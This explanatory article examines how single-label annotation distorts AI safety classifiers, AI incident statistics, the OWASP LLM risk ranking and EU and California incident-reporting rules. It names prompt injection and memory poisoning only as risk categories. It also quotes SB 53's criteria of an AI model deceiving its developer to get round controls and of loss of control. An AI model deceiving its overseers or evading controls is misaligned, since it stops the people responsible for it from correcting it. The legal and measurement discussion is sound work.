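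### How multi-label data become single-label again

Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard model on majority labels, although annotators had agreed only about 74 per cent of the time, so many items must have had a dissenting vote. The model has only two possible safety verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe". A company that relies on this verdict can't decide how to treat "Needs Caution" items, because it can't tell them apart from the rest.

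Ghosh and colleagues also used two rules to merge the labels for the chatbot responses. Three language models labelled each response, and the final record took the majority label for safety but the union of the harm categories. If one model assigned "fraud", another assigned "fraud" and "privacy", and the third labelled the response safe, the record would read "unsafe: fraud, privacy". The union keeps a category that only one model assigned, but a reader can't tell it from one that all three assigned.

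Researchers sometimes treat a dataset as single-label even though its creators designed it to be multi-label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes BeaverTails as giving each prompt one primary category that may overlap with others. The researchers used "non-violent unethical behavior" as the familiar class and built unfamiliar classes from categories such as drugs and hate speech. A conversation labeled as both non-violent unethical behavior and hate speech could therefore belong to both a familiar and an unfamiliar class.

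Comparing classifiers discards more information. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 safety filters onto one taxonomy and merges one filter's "Controversial" verdict with "Unsafe". *CourtGuard* (2026) lists reducing several fields to one safe-or-unsafe label as one reason a classifier and a dataset disagree.

A single harm label would lose more information the more often harms overlap. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine safety datasets into a benchmark of 32,460 conversations with 15 harm categories. Of the unsafe examples, 35.17 per cent involved more than one category. The overlap was probably higher before they merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

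If each of those overlapping examples involved exactly two harms and a test recorded only one, a perfect classifier would name about 135 harms per 100 unsafe examples. The test would count 35 of them as mistakes, so the classifier's precision, the share of its labels that match the test's, would be 74 per cent. A classifier could improve its score by leaving out correct labels.

Even with all the categories restored, a classifier can judge safety well but identify harms poorly. After Mo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 model on part of the benchmark, it correctly classified 88.2 per cent of test conversations from the same sources as safe or unsafe. Its macro-F1 for the harm categories was 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or adds false ones. Macro-F1 averages it over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.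 On conversations from two sources left out of training, the model's accuracy on safety was still 84.8 per cent, but its macro-F1 for the harm categories fell to 0.29.

The benchmark's gold labels also omit some uncertainty. Three language models first labelled every conversation and did not fully agree on 12,327 of them (38 per cent). Human annotators then chose the gold labels for those conversations, and these labels count the same in scoring as the undisputed ones.

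### Training on the majority or on the votes

Engineers usually train a classifier by reducing its cross-entropy loss. For one item, the loss is

L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the target for category k and qₖ is the probability that the classifier gives it. With a hard label, the target is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the rest. With a soft label, the target is the share of annotators who chose each category.

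Consider a message that 60 per cent of annotators call harmful. The table compares two classifiers, with the loss in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give:

| Probability given to "harmful" | Loss with the votes as target | Loss with the majority as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

With the votes as the target, the loss for a prediction of 0.99 is −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, because the classifier gave a 1 per cent chance to an answer that 40 per cent of annotators chose. The loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.60. With the majority label as the target, the second term disappears and the loss is lowest at 1, so training pushes the prediction towards 1 even though 40 per cent of annotators disagreed.

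The problem comes more from merging the votes than from using hard labels. If an engineer made each annotator's vote a separate hard-labelled example, the average loss would be the same as with the soft label. Majority labels also preserve some of the uncertainty if the data include many similar messages. If each message has five annotators drawn from a pool in which 60 per cent would call it harmful, the majority will call about 68 per cent of the messages harmful. A classifier that can't tell the messages apart will learn to predict 0.68. With 101 annotators per message, it would learn to predict about 0.98, so hiring more annotators and then discarding the individual votes makes the classifier more overconfident.

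Soft labels made from forced choices can't recover the harms that annotators had to leave out. In the cloned-voice case, only one annotator in five chose impersonation, so a classifier trained on those votes would learn that impersonation is unlikely, even though it certainly occurred. If annotators tick every harm that applies, the target for each category can be the share of annotators who ticked it, and the targets for fraud and impersonation can both be close to 1. The classifier can then learn which harms occurred and how many annotators saw each one.

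### How much the votes help

Researchers have studied these methods for years. In 2019, *CIFAR-10H* collected label distributions for small photographs. A 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues compared ways of training on disagreement, though Xu and Jurgens note that it mostly covered fairly objective tasks and left subjectivity out. In 2022, Davani and colleagues built models that use one shared representation of the text but have a separate output for each annotator. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, called it "obviously inappropriate" to train on merged labels for subjective tasks.

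In the competition's 2025 edition, gains depended heavily on the data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes four datasets, on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams predicted either the label distribution for each item or the label each annotator would choose.

The organisers stopped scoring predictions by cross-entropy, which earlier work had found to behave counterintuitively. For example, the loss is infinite if a system gives a probability of 0 to an answer that even one annotator chose. For irony, they used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. On a yes-or-no question, half of this distance is the error in the predicted share. In the 60–40 example, that error is 0 for the first classifier and 39 percentage points for the second.

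The irony dataset had 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages and 506 annotators, with about five labels per exchange. The best system's predicted share was off by 21 points on average, while a baseline that always gave the most frequent distribution in the training data was off by 26. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. The winning system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time and the baseline 31.6 per cent, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

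The gains were much larger on two datasets in which four people did all the labelling and explained their choices. The best error rate for judging whether one sentence follows from another was 12.4 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for the baseline. But the leading systems used the annotators' explanations, which a filter would not have for a message it has just received.

The top three systems all predicted individual annotators' labels first, then combined the predictions into a distribution. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the overall winner's predictions a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well these systems predict the labels of new annotators. A company that wants to know what its users would find harmful needs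 to make such predictions, because it has labels from very few of them.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

To test the choice of training target, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1 per cent of the comments.

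Carelessness probably explains little of this disagreement. On 450 hidden comments with clear answers, every annotator was right at least 95 per cent of the time. Yet the share of comments labelled sexist ranged from 33 to 55 per cent across the three Moroccan annotators, which suggests that they had different thresholds for sexism.

Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models with three kinds of target. These are the averages over both models and the three dialects:

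| Training target | Macro-F1 against the majority label | Average error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.751 | 25.4 points |
| Share of votes | 0.751 | 24.3 points |
| Each annotator's label | 0.755 | 23.5 points |

They also trained models on all three dialects together, which gave 16 comparisons between majority-label training and the other two methods. None showed a clear difference in macro-F1. The error in the predicted share clearly fell in only four comparisons and clearly rose in one.

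The averages combine gains on contested comments with losses on unanimous ones. Training on the share of votes brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the predictions simply moved towards the middle. Lowering a prediction from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, brings it closer to a two-to-one vote and further from a unanimous one, even if the classifier is no better at identifying which comments divide people.

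One direct test was whether the models could rank contested comments above unanimous ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 a perfect score. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.58 and 0.67, while a simple baseline that weighted the words in each comment scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Only the models trained on the share of votes beat marking every comment as contested, and they did so in three cases by overpredicting disagreement. In the worst of these, a model marked 56 per cent of the Egyptian comments as contested when the true figure was 25 per cent.

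Using only three annotators per comment makes any such test harder. If 20 per cent of a community finds a comment sexist, three members chosen at random will all agree 52 per cent of the time and split 48 per cent of the time, so no classifier can predict much better than chance whether that comment will count as contested. The same noise affects training, because three votes can only give a share of 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that soft labels add little with three annotators, but weaker evidence about what they would add with thirty.

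### Asking a language model how people would disagree

Language models could save the cost of those extra annotators if they could predict how the annotators would vote. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets, covering hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot answers. Its 60 set-ups combined three styles of reasoning, five model sizes, two ways of obtaining a distribution, and prompts with and without examples.

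Asking a model directly what share of people would say yes gave a closer match to the human distribution than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers, in 92.5 per cent of comparisons on ordinary items and 98.3 per cent on contested ones. Repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label. A team that runs a model several times and treats the spread of its answers as human disagreement is therefore using the worse method for estimating that disagreement.

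Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer. On contested items, the reasoning models did better in only 18 per cent of the comparisons. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model diverged, the reasoning models' answers usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. The chat models did better when they had to reason step by step before answering, so reasoning was not harmful in itself.

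The results on contested items are less impressive when compared with a simple guess. Ni and colleagues chose items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes, so answering "50 per cent" every time would be off by at most 17 points. On hate speech, the best language model was off by 17.0 points on average, and the small models fine-tuned on human votes were off by about 25. The test shows that reasoning models gave answers that were too extreme, but a model could do well on it without understanding why people disagreed.

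Human votes helped more on a random sample of hate-speech items, where a constant guess is less useful. The better of the two fine-tuned models was off by 11.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the best language model. Its uncertainty also tracked human disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.55 versus 0.46.

Those language models are now old, but Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar limit in a newer one, GPT-5.6 Terra. When they asked it how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist, its average error on the combined test set was 20 points, compared with 22 for the best fine-tuned model. Its macro-F1 was also slightly higher than when they asked for a plain yes or no. But it was poor at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones, scoring 0.60, the same as the word-based baseline.

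### Testing on the labels that hid the disagreement

Majority labels are a poor test of whether a classifier has learned about disagreement. In the 60–40 example, both classifiers classify the message as harmful at the usual 0.5 threshold, so they get the same accuracy. A classifier that predicts 0.45 because it has correctly learned the minority's view is marked wrong, while one that predicts 0.99 is marked right. The lack of improvement in macro-F1 therefore shows that soft labels do little to help predict the majority label, but not whether they help with anything else.

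Calibration scores can hide the same problem. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time, so its score depends on what counts as correct. Ni and colleagues point out that if annotators split 60–40 on an item and the majority answer counts as correct, a model that is 100 per cent confident in that answer has no calibration error. If the test instead used the answer of a randomly chosen annotator, the same model would be overconfident by 40 points.

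Two classifiers with similar scores can also fail in opposite ways. On the combined Arabic test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799 when asked for a yes or no, and the better fine-tuned model had 0.771. Between 71 and 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, often on religious advice about modesty or neutral debate about gender roles. The fine-tuned models more often missed sexism that contained no open insult. A platform that chose between them by macro-F1 alone could unexpectedly remove religious discussion or leave up sexist advice.

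Some of these errors are only disagreements with the majority. The classifiers were wrong on 30 to 45 per cent of contested comments, compared with 9 to 23 per cent of unanimous ones. One of the three annotators always disagrees with the majority on a contested comment, so an annotator chosen at random would be counted wrong 33 per cent of the time. Other errors are harder to excuse because they contradict all three annotators. Of the 35 pieces of religious or modesty advice in one group of GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms, all three annotators had labelled 23 as not sexist.

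Classifiers can rank differently when they are tested against the full distribution of annotators' labels instead of the majority label. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in which the top team on majority labels came between 14th and 16th when the organisers scored predictions against the full distribution. But testing against distributions favours classifiers trained to predict them, and it can reward cautious predictions that are slightly wrong about everything. Reporting scores separately for contested and unanimous items exposes this, and testing on votes from new annotators would show whether a classifier had learned more than the habits of a few people.

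### When the filter has to decide

Engineers can defend majority labels by pointing out that a filter must eventually allow or block each message, even when annotators disagree. This is a good argument if the company wants the majority's decision and considers wrongly blocking a message as bad as wrongly allowing one. It is also a good argument when annotators apply a clear written policy.

The votes matter more if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that a company considers it four times as bad to let a threat through as to block a harmless message, and uses the share of people who feel threatened as its estimate of the risk. If q is the predicted share, the company should block a message whenever 4q > 1 − q, that is, whenever q is above 20 per cent. If 30 per cent of people find a kind of message threatening, a classifier that has learned the votes will predict 30 per cent and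 block it. One that has learned the majority labels of five annotators will predict about 16 per cent and let it through, even though the company's own priorities favour blocking it.

The company could lower the second classifier's threshold to catch these messages, but it would need some of the original votes to know how far to lower it. It would also have to check the threshold each time it updated the classifier. OpenAI warns that policies based on its moderation scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes.

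A filter can also send the messages it is uncertain about to a person. OpenAI suggests using its scores for this, and it costs less than asking several people about every message. But a classifier's uncertainty only weakly predicts human disagreement. In the Arabic experiment, even the best ranking score was 0.67, which means that a contested comment would rank below a unanimous one about a third of the time. A company that sends only the classifier's uncertain cases to reviewers will miss many messages that people would dispute, so it should also have several people label a random sample of the messages the classifier was confident about.

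## How single labels change counts, trends and rankings

Researchers and officials add up thousands of labels. If many incidents involve more than one harm, the rule for choosing which harm to record can change the totals a great deal.

### One collection, three sets of counts

Suppose a team reads 200 incidents. Fraud is the only harm in 90 of them, misinformation is the only harm in 50, and 60 involve both. The team could publish any of these rows:

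| Labelling rule | Fraud | Misinformation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, fraud first | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| One label, misinformation first | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Every label that applies | 150 | 110 | 260 |

Fraud is three times as common as misinformation under one single-label rule and less common under the other, although nobody has made a mistake.

The fraud-first counts are useful if each incident has to go to one place. If a regulator sends every case involving fraud to one office and the rest to another, the offices will receive 150 and 50 cases. The 150 is also a correct count of all incidents involving fraud. But the 50 covers only misinformation without fraud, and readers can't know this unless the team publishes its rule. Counts under a primary-focus rule are harder to interpret, because annotators decide case by case which harm is the main one, and the fraud count could be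 anything from 90 to 150.

The multi-label counts show how many incidents involved each harm. The shares, 75 and 55 per cent, add up to more than 100 per cent, so they don't belong in a pie chart. With only two categories and no unlabelled incidents, a reader can work out the overlap (150 + 110 − 200 = 60). With more categories, the totals usually don't determine which harms occurred together, so the team should also publish the number of incidents with each combination. Here those numbers are 90, 50 and 60, and a reader can calculate every row of the table from them.

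In Popchanovska and colleagues' study of responses to AI incidents, 1,218 records had 4,500 labels, about 3.7 each. Keeping only one label per record would have discarded nearly three quarters of the labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which describes the Incident Tracker's severity ratings, warns that counts overlap across categories.

### How a rule can look like a trend

If the team uses the misinformation-first rule one year and the fraud-first rule the next, fraud appears to rise by two thirds and misinformation to fall by more than half, even if both years have the same mix of incidents.

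Applying the same rule every year can still produce a misleading trend. Suppose that in the following year, 90 incidents involve only fraud, 30 involve only misinformation and 100 involve both. Under the fraud-first rule, the misinformation count falls from 50 to 30, even though the number of incidents involving misinformation rises from 110 to 130.

Detailed tie-breaking rules make labels more reproducible, but they can also create artificial trends. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assign each of 9,001 incidents one primary risk from the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Under one of its rules, a fabricated political video counts as misinformation if nobody has identified who was behind it, and as disinformation if a campaign, a state or a named political group produced or spread it. If journalists got better at tracing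 such videos, the misinformation count would fall and the disinformation count would rise, even if the videos themselves didn't change. The two models agreed well on the primary risk (kappa of 0.88 to 0.90), but that doesn't show how many incidents had a second risk.

The width of the categories also matters. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk behind each incident. They could check this for 1,901 incidents:

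| Categories used for matching | Incidents whose risk the company never disclosed | The same, for harms to society |
|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 50% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 42% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 33% |

Here, "harms to society" means damage to shared information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The researchers prefer the narrow categories because a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate is hardly a warning about damage to public debate. Their reasoning seems right, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of allowing a second label. If an incident involved two risks and the company had disclosed only the one the coder didn't choose, the incident would still count as undisclosed.

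Changing the labelling model can also change the counts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that researchers can make almost any result statistically significant by picking the model and prompt that produce it, and that even defensible choices can lead to wrong conclusions. It recommends choosing the set-ups in advance and reporting the results of all of them.

Every day, Pinterest uses labels from language models to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team keeps the model version fixed where it can and periodically relabels old content as policies and prompts change. If the estimate jumps, the team labels the same sample again and has experts check the most influential cases before accepting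 the change as real.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Sometimes the label is simply wrong. The correction for attack success rates works for any yes-or-no category. Statisticians usually write it with sensitivity, the share of incidents in the category that annotators label "yes" (the TPR), and specificity, the share of other incidents that they label "no" (1 − FPR):

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

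*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose annotators label 20 per cent of incidents as fraud, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected share is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14 per cent. In a collection of 1,000 incidents, about 143 would be fraud. The annotators would correctly label about 114 of those and wrongly label about 86 others as fraud, for a total of 200.

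The corrected share depends heavily on the error rates. It would be 20 per cent with a specificity of 0.95 and about 8 per cent with 0.85. If a team switched from a model with a specificity of 0.90 to one with 0.85, its observed share would rise from 20 to 24 per cent even if the incidents stayed the same.

False positives matter most for rare harms. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that makes up 0.1 per cent of views. If the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless views, about half of the views it flags are harmless.

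Error rates can also differ between the groups that a researcher wants to compare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models' answers to biology questions. The LLM judge's error rates differed greatly between the two models, and a correction that assumed equal rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Anyone correcting a trend should therefore measure the error rates separately for different years, because recent deepfake scams may be easier or harder to label than older email scams. The paper also shows that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1.

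The error rates have to come from a sample with trusted labels, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a calibration dataset. If people disagree about what the category includes, the correction can't determine which definition to use, because it reproduces whichever one the trusted annotators applied. Suppose a model follows the fraud-first rule perfectly and labels 50 of the 200 incidents as misinformation. If the trusted annotators follow the same rule, the model's sensitivity is 1 and the corrected count is 50. If they tick every harm instead, its sensitivity is 50/110, or 0.45, and the corrected count is 110.

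### A security ranking built from 6,639 incidents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. The list published in August 2026 gives three quarters of the weight to a survey of about 29 practitioners and one quarter to incident data. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tried to correct the incident counts for labelling errors and estimate the ranking's uncertainty. Both help to lead the OWASP project, but their analysis isn't an official release.

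Lambros and Wilson's collection has 6,639 labelled incidents, 6,297 from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC repository of AI harms. Three language models each assigned every incident to one of 20 risks or marked it "out of scope". Lambros and Wilson recorded whether all three agreed, two agreed or all three differed, so later users can find the contested incidents.

They describe the use of the "out of scope" label inconsistently. They report that the models' consensus gave 2,394 incidents this label, but also that the classifier never used it and assigned every incident to one of the 20 risks. About 38 per cent of the incidents in their human-checked sample fitted none of the risks, so if the classifier never used the label, the counts for popular categories are too high.

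Precision, the share of incidents with a given label that really belong there, ranged from 93 per cent for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a system's instructions, down to 13 per cent. Lambros and Wilson explain several of the weakest results by confusion between particular categories:

| Label | Precision | Confused with | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 13% | Data and model poisoning | The attacks are closely related |
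| Hidden context exposure | 31% | Prompt injection | Attackers expose hidden instructions in order to write better injections |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | 44% | Misinformation; weaponised abuse | A political deepfake can be all three |

Many of the "errors" in the lower two rows may be ties between labels that both apply. A political deepfake is misleading in its content, a weapon in its purpose and visual in its medium, so the scheme's labels overlap, as they do in the invented menu of harms. The human reviewer also had to choose one label, so a label that applied but was the reviewer's second choice counted as wrong.

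In simplified form, the correction multiplies the number of labels by the precision and divides by the recall (another name for sensitivity). If 100 incidents have a label with 13 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall, the corrected count is 100 × 0.13 / 0.50 = 26. But Lambros and Wilson didn't know the error rates exactly, so they used a Bayesian measurement-error model, which gives each rate a range of plausible values. They drew 16,000 sets of values and ranked the risks in each, which produced a range of ranks for every risk. Most of the ranges span ten places or more. These are the five risks on which the experts and the incidents differed most:

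| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank | 90% interval for incident rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4–18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6–20 |
| Tool interface exploitation | 7 | 16 | 6–20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1–5 |
| Weaponised abuse | 17 | 8 | 3–15 |

Across the 17 risks that Lambros and Wilson could compare, the weighted kappa between the experts' ranking and the ranking from incident data was about 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. This kappa measures how similarly the two rankings order the risks, not how well annotators agree.

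The interval for misinformation is misleadingly narrow. Lambros and Wilson attribute its high rank largely to the AIAAIC records, but all 323 of their dedicated precision checks used vulnerability records. For the AI-harm records, the model starts by treating every precision from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. For 16 of the 20 risks, it also assumes that the classifier found only about 1 per cent of the AI harms, so each correctly labelled incident would stand for about a hundred. The interval also excludes uncertainty about whether a deepfake should count as misinformation or weaponised abuse.

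The count of 863 incidents for weaponised abuse is also odd. The collection has only 342 AI-harm records, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from the vulnerability databases, which mostly describe software flaws. Lambros and Wilson attribute the count to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation, but many of the 521 may be misclassified.

Lambros and Wilson say prompt injection ranks low in the incident data because companies defend against it and fewer attacks succeed. Single labels may also lower its rank. If an attacker uses an injection to steal data and the classifier labels the incident by its result, the injection is not counted. The recall correction can restore such cases only if the reviewer labelled them as injections.

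One reviewer decided the reference labels for 1,200 incidents, first from the text alone and then after seeing the models' votes. The initial label differed from the models' consensus in about 900 cases (75 per cent) and the final label in 553, so the reviewer switched to the consensus at least 340 times. The votes may have revealed something the reviewer had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to them, and without a second reviewer nobody can tell which. On a separate set of 46 incidents collected by another OWASP group, the classifier reproduced only 26 per cent of the label assignments.

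Lambros and Wilson conclude that the ranking is robust because four other classifiers didn't improve on it, and because its order correlated at 0.918 with the order in the reference labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four had already voted in the original classification and all the comparisons used the same reviewer's single labels. A reviewer who broke ties differently could have produced a different order.

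The combined ranking is presented much better than a plain list. It puts prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure together at the top, with a 99 and a 95 per cent chance respectively of being among the top three. It leaves the last four risks unordered because the data can't separate them, whereas the official list gives all ten risks a position.

### The reported rise in fraud

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents that the Incident Tracker labels "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" rose every year from 2021 to 2025. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. The Tracker gives each incident only one domain, so the seven domain counts, including 567 for malicious actors and 196 for misinformation, add up to exactly 1,498.

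Tie-breaking alone probably can't explain the rise. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article based on the Tracker, reports that incidents involving malicious actors, the domain that includes fraud, have increased eightfold since 2022. If such incidents had been as common in 2022, the language model would have had to put at least seven in eight of them in another domain that year. One model with one prompt seems unlikely to do that for 2022 and then stop. The share of incidents labelled as intentional also rose every year, and that field doesn't require a choice between fraud and misinformation. However, this only partly confirms the rise, because the same model filled in both fields from the same reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts also mix the frequency of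 harm with how widely people use AI and how readily incidents get reported.

Single labels could explain more of the declines in other categories. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so when fraud's share grows, the combined share of the rest falls. MIT also reports a falling share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness. If those incidents rose from 40 to 60 while the total rose from 100 to 300, their share would fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

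Misinformation figures are especially easy to misread. Booth reports that misinformation incidents fell in 2025. In Allmendinger and colleagues' version of the MIT categories, false content counts as misinformation only if nobody intended to deceive. If the Tracker's model uses the same definition, a deepfake scam counts as fraud, not misinformation, and the misinformation count could fall even as people encounter more false content.

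Published shares can also change between versions of the Tracker. An earlier version put 35 per cent of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk level, and a newer one puts 26 per cent there. The collection grew from about 1,200 incidents to about 1,600, but the number of high-risk incidents went from roughly 425 to 415. Either almost none of the added incidents were high-risk, or MIT reclassified some of the old ones. Reclassification seems more likely because MIT's pilot tested new wording for these levels, but MIT doesn't give a reason for the change. The two percentages therefore shouldn't be read as a trend.

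A researcher could test the fraud trend using the Tracker's severity ratings for financial loss. If the number of incidents with more than negligible financial loss rose along with the fraud label, the choice between the fraud and misinformation labels could not explain the whole rise. People should also check a sample from each year, because the model could overrate financial loss in the same recent incidents that it wrongly labels as fraud.

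## When one category is needed, and how a record can keep the rest

People who handle AI incidents have practical reasons to want one category per case. A manager has to give each case to one team, published totals are easier to read if they add up, and an analyst comparing years needs counts that follow the same rule. Companies also need to know whether, and how soon, they must legally report an incident. The main AI reporting laws don't require exclusive categories, although the legal reason seems the strongest because a missed report can lead to a penalty.

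### What triggers a legal report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident is serious if it leads to any of four kinds of harm: to life or health, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, sets different deadlines for different harms, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

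| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

One incident can fit several rows. Suppose a company's system for assessing welfare claims unlawfully rejects applicants from an ethnic minority in three countries at once, and one of them dies after losing support. Under a primary-focus rule, an annotator would probably choose "death", and the company would think it had ten days to report. But the incident is also a widespread infringement, so the report is due in two days. To meet every deadline that applies, the company has to check each criterion and use the shortest deadline.

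A primary label can also hide the only harm a company has to report. Some providers already report incidents under other EU laws, and Article 73 then requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft gives the example of an AI system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and systematically cuts off low-income areas. If the provider recorded this only as an infrastructure failure, it could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report under the AI Act.

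The law also covers reporting under uncertainty. A provider must report once it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, and after a death it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. If nobody knows after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, the provider should submit an initial report anyway, according to the draft guidance. A record that allows only "yes" or "no" would not let the provider note that this question is still open.

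Article 73 therefore requires a clear decision on each criterion, but not a choice between them. Those decisions can be difficult. For example, under the draft guidance, serious damage to property should make the property unusable for its intended purpose and should in any case exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price.

The date when the duty starts to bind companies is less clear than the deadlines. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that date. But the amendment postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment did not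 postpone Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, treats it as having applied to some product-related systems since August 2026. An authority probably could not enforce it widely before the classification rules apply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a list of criteria. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

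- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised,
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury,
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If thieves stole a model's weights and used them in an attack that killed sixty people, the incident could meet the first two criteria. The developer would not have to choose between them, because either one requires a report within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it, whatever the type of incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

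The choice of categories matters more when California publishes its figures, because the public can't obtain the underlying incident reports through records requests, according to the news organisation CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual report on them is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the annual report gives each incident only one category, outside researchers won't be able to tell which incidents fit more than one.

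### One cause of death, with the others kept

Statisticians who count deaths have dealt with this problem for much longer. Many people die with several serious illnesses, but the national totals for each cause have to add up to the number of people who died. Statisticians therefore use the World Health Organization's rules to select one underlying cause from a certificate that lists several.

A doctor fills in a death certificate in two parts. The first is a chain of causes, with the condition that led directly to death at the top and the one that started the chain on the lowest line. The second lists other conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of the chain. For example, a certificate might list pneumonia caused by lung cancer in the first part and diabetes in the second.

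A coder or a computer program then looks for the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that caused a fatal injury. If the lowest entry could have caused everything above it, the coder normally starts with that entry, here lung cancer. Further rules cover certificates with an impossible order or a lowest entry that is too vague. Coders look for the start of the chain because preventing it would prevent everything that followed. Few AI harm schemes include an equally clear reason for their choice of main harm.

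US mortality files store the underlying cause of each death and the other conditions on the certificate, with room for up to twenty conditions per death. Researchers can therefore count how often a disease was the underlying cause and how often it was mentioned at all. In 2017, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, diabetes was the underlying cause of about 84,000 deaths but appeared on about 271,000 certificates. The first figure is right for a table that counts each death once. Someone planning care for people with diabetes would badly underestimate the disease's role by using that figure alone, since it covers only 31 per cent of the certificates that mention diabetes.

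Some doctors list every condition a patient had, while others list only the obvious ones, so the larger figure for diabetes could rise simply because doctors filled in certificates more thoroughly. Counts of secondary labels in an incident database could rise the same way if editors became more diligent.

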